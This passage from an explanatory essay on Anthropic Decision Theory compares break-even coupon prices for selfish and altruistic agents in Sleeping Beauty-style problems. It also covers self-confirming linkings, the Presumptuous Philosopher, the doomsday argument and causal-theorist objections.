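| What the agent cares about | Value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or everyone's total | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Itself, physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Itself, psychologically | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
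| Everyone's total, if it exists | 1 − 5x/4 | 4/5 |
| Everyone's average, if it exists | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |

Beauty reached the same three prices by combining halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT. The agents here differ only in what they value. They all give heads a probability of 1/2 and treat the purchases as linked.

### What does a selfish agent want?

We can't tell from everyday selfishness which of the two Jacks is really selfish. People in ordinary life don't have copies, so both kinds of selfishness lead to the same acts.

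Building selfishness out of simpler attitudes doesn't help either. Armstrong describes a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails hate each other. If both buy at price x, their gains cancel, leaving only the loss on heads, so buying is worth −x/2. He suggests treating selfishness as an even mixture of this hatred and impersonal concern. Averaging −x/2 with 1 − 3x/2 gives 1/2 − x, and a break-even price of 1/2. But if the hater is also pleased when her enemy exists alone and loses money, buying is worth zero to her at any price. The same mixture then gives 1/2 − 3x/4, and a break-even price of 2/3.

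A psychologically selfish agent can also disagree with her earlier self. Suppose the machine always uses Room 1 on heads, and she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on heads, but only after someone tells her that she is in Room 1. Before she hears this, she thinks that on tails she would have only an even chance of being the buyer. A policy of buying at price x is then worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/2 to her, so she would want to pay up to 2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she knows that any loss on tails would be hers, and she pays only up to 1/2. The news changes what she wants as well as what she knows, because she no longer cares what happens in Room 2. The consistency principle assumes that preferences stay the same, so it doesn't determine which price she should pay.

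The post *Where do selfish values come from?* considers whether agents should freeze their selfish values or rewind them, and concludes that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism. This is a practical difficulty for ADT, which can't recommend a price until someone has specified the utility function.

### Linking agents who are not identical

ADT also needs a way to tell which decisions are linked. Suppose two programs are identical except that one is instructed to assume that the other will choose as it does. Acting on that assumption may lead it to choose differently from the other, which would make the assumption false.

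Armstrong therefore looks for "self-confirming linkings". A linking is an assumption about how the agents' decisions are related, for example that they all choose alike. It is self-confirming if it turns out true when all the agents believe it and maximize their own expected utility on that basis. An ADT agent accepts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same.

In his example, two Beauties with impersonal goals can buy the usual coupon, but one of them dislikes trading, which takes 5p off the value of buying for her. If they believe they will choose alike, buying is worth 1 − 3x/2 to one and 5p less to the other. If they treat their decisions as separate, each counts only her own coupon, and the values are 1/2 − x and 5p less:

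| Price | Value if linked | Value if separate | Is the linking self-confirming? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | +10p and +5p | −10p and −15p | yes | both buy |
| 66p | +1p and −4p | −16p and −21p | no | both refuse |
| 70p | −5p and −10p | −20p and −25p | yes | both refuse |

At 60p, believing in the link leads both to buy, which makes the belief true. At 66p, that belief would lead only one of them to buy, so they can't accept the belief. They then decide separately and both refuse. The linking fails at prices between about 63p and 67p, even though the two Beauties still make the same choice.

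Agents that differ from each other may also have several linkings to choose from. Suppose one joint plan gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, another gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, and both get nothing if they don't coordinate. Each plan works if both expect it, and the theory doesn't determine which they should adopt. Armstrong acknowledges that there may be no option everyone prefers, and sets aside the negotiation this would require. It is also unclear whether agents should agree on a linking before or after they discover which of them has an unusual preference.

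One possible answer is for agents to accept whatever division they would have chosen before knowing who they were, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In simple cases, this would let them trade without threats or bargaining. But a selfish Adam who followed the rule would bet as if he were almost certain to have no descendants. If he doesn't follow the rule, his decisions aren't linked to theirs, and he uses the ordinary chance of pregnancy.

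### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns two theories of the universe. On one, there are a trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion trillion trillion. Physics gives no reason to prefer either, and some physicists are about to run an experiment to test which is true. A philosopher tells them that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, because SIA makes it a trillion trillion times as likely. He offers to bet at those odds and keeps offering even when strong experimental evidence goes against him.

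To apply ADT, we need to know how many such philosophers there are. If there is exactly one in either universe, even SIA treats the two theories as equally likely, since he knows that he is that philosopher. So suppose the smaller universe contains one and the larger contains n, where n is a trillion trillion. All of them can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is the larger one. A total utilitarian values buying at

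1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × n(1 − x)

and pays up to n/(n + 1), a tiny fraction of a penny below £1. A psychologically selfish philosopher gains nothing from the others' winnings and pays up to 50p.

Armstrong thinks people find the story absurd because they imagine a selfish philosopher, while they usually imagine Beauty as impersonal or as caring about all her wakings. He finds the total utilitarian's bet no stranger than other choices that maximize expected utility when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities very small. If the larger universe is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet. Some philosophers may be altruistic and others selfish, but the altruists wouldn't conclude from this that their bets benefit the selfish ones. The two groups would choose differently even if they believed their decisions were linked, so the link isn't self-confirming.

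In his account, however, altruism isn't the only motive that leads to the extreme odds. A physically selfish philosopher would certainly exist in the larger universe but would have only a 1 in n chance of existing in the smaller one. The philosopher therefore values buying at 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/n, and so pays as much as the total utilitarian. Beluga recognizes that the story counts against a price of 2/3 for selfish people but doesn't consider it a very strong objection.

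ADT treats the doomsday argument in a similar way. Suppose event X has probability 1/2 and would ensure humanity's survival, making the total number of people who ever live 1,000 times larger. Event Y also has probability 1/2 but is unrelated to survival. An average utilitarian must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. If she wins on X, she always divides the pound among the larger population, but if she wins on Y, half the time she divides it among the smaller one. The coupon on Y is therefore worth about 500 times as much to her. She bets as though she expected humanity to die out, even though she gives survival a probability of 1/2. Armstrong attributes the bet to a quirk of her values.

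### Would a causal theorist accept the principles?

A causal theorist is most likely to reject the principle of irrelevant inside details. The principle compares situations by the combined results of the agents' linked decisions, but CDT evaluates what one agent's act causes while the other agents' acts stay fixed. If the deterministic twins' choices are linked, the principle makes their dilemma equivalent to one person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Anyone who thinks the twins should defect will say this equivalence already assumes the evidential answer.

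Armstrong answers by treating agents as programs, which he hopes will avoid the debate about causes and counterfactuals. If a program assumes that an identical program will make the same choice, its assumption is true, and he accepts that this could lead the two to cooperate in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma. But causal theorists already accept that the deterministic twins' choices match and still recommend defecting, so describing the twins as programs doesn't answer them.

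He has a better reply in terms of self-confirming linkings. CDT has a self-confirming linking too, since agents who all treat their decisions as separate will act as they expect each other to. But in many situations another self-confirming linking is better for every agent, as mutual cooperation is for the twins. A CDT agent who is about to be duplicated has reason to care about this if it values all its future selves but each duplicate will value only its own future. It can foresee that the duplicates will compete, so it would want to give them different values before they separate. That supports adopting linking as a policy in advance, but it doesn't show that a duplicate who hasn't made such a commitment should act as though it controlled the other.

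A causal theorist who accepts thirding pays 2/3, the same price as the impersonal agent, without relying on the disputed principle. But she reaches that price only by using the self-locating credence that ADT leaves out.

### Expecting to see Monday

Some of ADT's critics on internet forums object that probabilities are useful for more than making decisions. When Beauty looks at a calendar, she will see one particular day, and her credence that it is Monday describes how strongly she should expect to see Monday. Likewise, the absent-minded driver's probability of being at the first junction matches how often he is there, even if he can choose the best policy without using that probability.

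Armstrong points out that if we repeat the experiment to find the correct expectation, the result depends on what we count. Suppose the incubator runs a million times and everyone it creates guesses tails. About 1 million of the 1.5 million people created are right, or 2/3, but the guess is right in only about half of the runs. He treats probabilities as tools for making decisions, without any separate objective meaning, so he sees no need to choose between these ways of counting.

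More exotic copying makes it less clear what to expect. If ten identical copies of someone exist and nine are about to see one picture while the tenth sees another, she might expect the first picture with 90% probability. If she thinks that identical copies count as one person, she might say 50%. And if two identical copies are about to merge, it is hard to say whether each has a 50% chance of dying. The critics reply that confusion about such cases doesn't make it meaningless to ask what day the calendar will show.

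The dispute also affects how Beauty should bet if she cares only about the present and eats her winnings immediately, as in Conitzer's chocolate example. Armstrong thinks she should bet as if heads and tails were equally likely, because on tails she will remember only one of the two bars. But if she doesn't care what she will remember, she can adopt either kind of selfishness, and her price for a bet on tails will be 1/2 or 2/3 depending on which she adopts. Halfers and thirders would explain the same two prices by her credence in tails. Under ADT, she instead decides which possible people count as her. That may be a reasonable way to choose a bet, but it doesn't tell her how surprised to be if she learns that it is Tuesday.
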